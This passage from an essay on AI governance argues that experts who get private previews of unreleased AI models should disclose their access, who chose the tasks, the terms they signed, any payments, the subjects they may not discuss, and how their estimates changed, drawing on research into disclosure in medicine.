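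How listeners learn about the conflict also matters. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), found that people trusted an adviser less after she disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow her advice, because refusing would seem to accuse her of dishonesty. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. A senator who learns of an expert's fee from the expert in a meeting may feel awkward about raising doubts, so her staff should tell her about it beforehand.

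### What medicine learned

Medicine has much more experience with disclosure rules. Medical journals have long asked authors to declare their ties to industry, and in 2009 the main international group of journal editors introduced a standard form. These forms depend on authors' honesty. In 2018 José Baselga resigned as chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, after The New York Times and ProPublica reported that he had not disclosed millions of dollars in industry payments in his research papers.

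Reporters could find many of those payments because American drug and device makers must report what they pay doctors. The government has published the figures since 2014 in a register called Open Payments. Few patients use it. *Public Awareness of and Contact With Physicians Who Receive Industry Payments* (Pham-Kanter and colleagues, 2017) found that about 65% of the people surveyed had recently seen a doctor who took such payments, but only 5% knew whether their own doctor had taken any. The register is more useful to journalists, hospitals and researchers, who can check thousands of doctors at once.

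Researchers have also used the register to study small gifts. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) compared it with prescriptions for older Americans. Doctors who had accepted even one meal connected with a drug, usually worth less than $20, prescribed more of that drug than other doctors did. The meals may not have caused the difference, because companies may invite doctors who already like a product. Still, the link is a reason to disclose a dinner or a flight as well as a large fee.

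Even expert readers may ignore a declaration of interests. In an experiment at a journal of emergency medicine, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) told some peer reviewers, but not others, about authors' conflicts of interest. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* reports that the two groups gave papers similar ratings. The reviewers may have thought the conflicts had not damaged the papers, or may not have known how to allow for them.

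The best lesson for AI is that both the company and the expert should report the tie. Each developer could publish a list of the outsiders it gave private access, with the dates, any payment and any restrictions on what they may say. Readers could then compare an expert's account with the company's and see how many people attended briefings without commenting publicly, which individual disclosures cannot show.

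Publishing a full list would have drawbacks. Foreign spies and criminals could use it to choose targets while the model was still secret, so companies might need to wait months before publishing it. In the meantime, an official could keep the full list so that a company could not quietly remove a name after a disagreement. Some people would also refuse an invitation rather than appear on the list, including critics who do not want to look friendly with the company.

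Disclosure is not enough for some serious conflicts of interest. A government employee who evaluates a company's model should not take money from that company, even if she reports it openly. Christiano's recusal reflects this by keeping him out of decisions where his two roles conflict.

### Six disclosures for experts

An expert can tell readers most of what they need in a short statement. For example:

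> In May I spent three hours with an unreleased model at the developer's office. I brought four problems of my own, and the developer's staff chose two more. The model solved three of mine and both of theirs. I signed a confidentiality agreement that covers the model's design until release. The company could not edit or block this article. It paid my train fare and nothing else. Before the visit I thought there was a 20% chance that such a model could do useful research in my field. I now think it is 50%, mainly because of the model's work on one of my own problems.

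Readers need to know what form of access the expert had, how long she spent and, if possible, which version of the model she saw. They can then avoid mistaking three hours of testing for a full assessment, and can tell later whether the company released a different model. The disclosure takes a sentence or two, though she has to take notes during the visit. If the company objects that the details may reveal its plans or a dangerous ability, she can usually be less specific, for example by saying that she spent an afternoon testing one system on cybersecurity.

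An adviser should disclose who chose the tasks she saw the system perform, because readers need this to judge how much a success proves. If the company chose a task, she also has to ask how many attempts it made, which may annoy her host, and report any refusal to answer. If she chose the tasks herself, saying so can give readers false confidence, because the company may have suggested suitable topics in advance or trained the model on similar problems. She should therefore say which of her tasks the company could not have anticipated.

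An expert who has been privately briefed should disclose the terms she signed, because readers need them to interpret her silence. Ideally the company would publish its standard contract so that each expert could link to it, though it would lose some bargaining power because experts could compare terms. Sometimes the agreement itself has to stay secret for a while. The expert should then avoid public comment on the subject until she can mention the agreement. This is a serious drawback, since it removes some of the best-informed people from the debate, but otherwise her audience will mistake her for an outsider.

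An expert should disclose what she received from the company, including fees, travel, shares, free use of models, job offers and titles, as well as the access itself. She should give at least a rough amount, because "I have worked with the company" could mean that it paid her train fare or half her income. Disclosure reduces her privacy, and readers may dismiss a good argument because of who paid her. A stronger objection is that disclosure can encourage advisers to exaggerate, as it did in the coin experiment. She can reduce that risk by refusing payments that depend on her opinion or the company's success, and by having someone without ties to the company check her claims before she publishes them.

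An adviser should name the subjects she may not discuss and state whether the company can block her conclusions, because readers cannot allow for an omission they don't know about. But such a list can itself reveal a secret. If she alone says that she may not discuss biological weapons, people will guess that she saw something alarming. The company can prevent this by giving everyone it briefs the same list of restricted subjects, whatever they saw. This makes the list less informative, but readers still learn which subjects she would have to avoid regardless of what she saw.

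Disclosure is harder for a director such as Christiano. If he announced after each committee meeting whether his estimate of the danger had changed, people could work out a good deal about the models under review. He could instead state whether a particular lecture relies on confidential evidence, and publish his general estimate on fixed dates unrelated to OpenAI's releases.

**What changed her mind.** She should give her estimates from before and after the visit and identify the evidence that mattered most, so that people who started with a different view can use her evidence without adopting her conclusion. In the example, she went from odds of 1:4 to 1:1, so she treated the visit as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. A reader who gave the claim a 5% chance and trusts her judgement of the evidence should move to about 17%. If another guest also reports 50% but started at 45%, his likelihood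 ratio is only about 1.2, and the same reader should move from 5% to about 6%.

Many experts would object that they don't think in exact percentages, and that people who have just changed their minds misremember what they believed before. Writing down a rough estimate before the visit mostly solves the second problem. It takes a few minutes, though the expert may be embarrassed if the estimate turns out to be badly wrong. An expert who dislikes numbers can still name the result that surprised her and say what she had expected. If nothing surprised her, she should report that too, because reporters are much less likely to ask about it.
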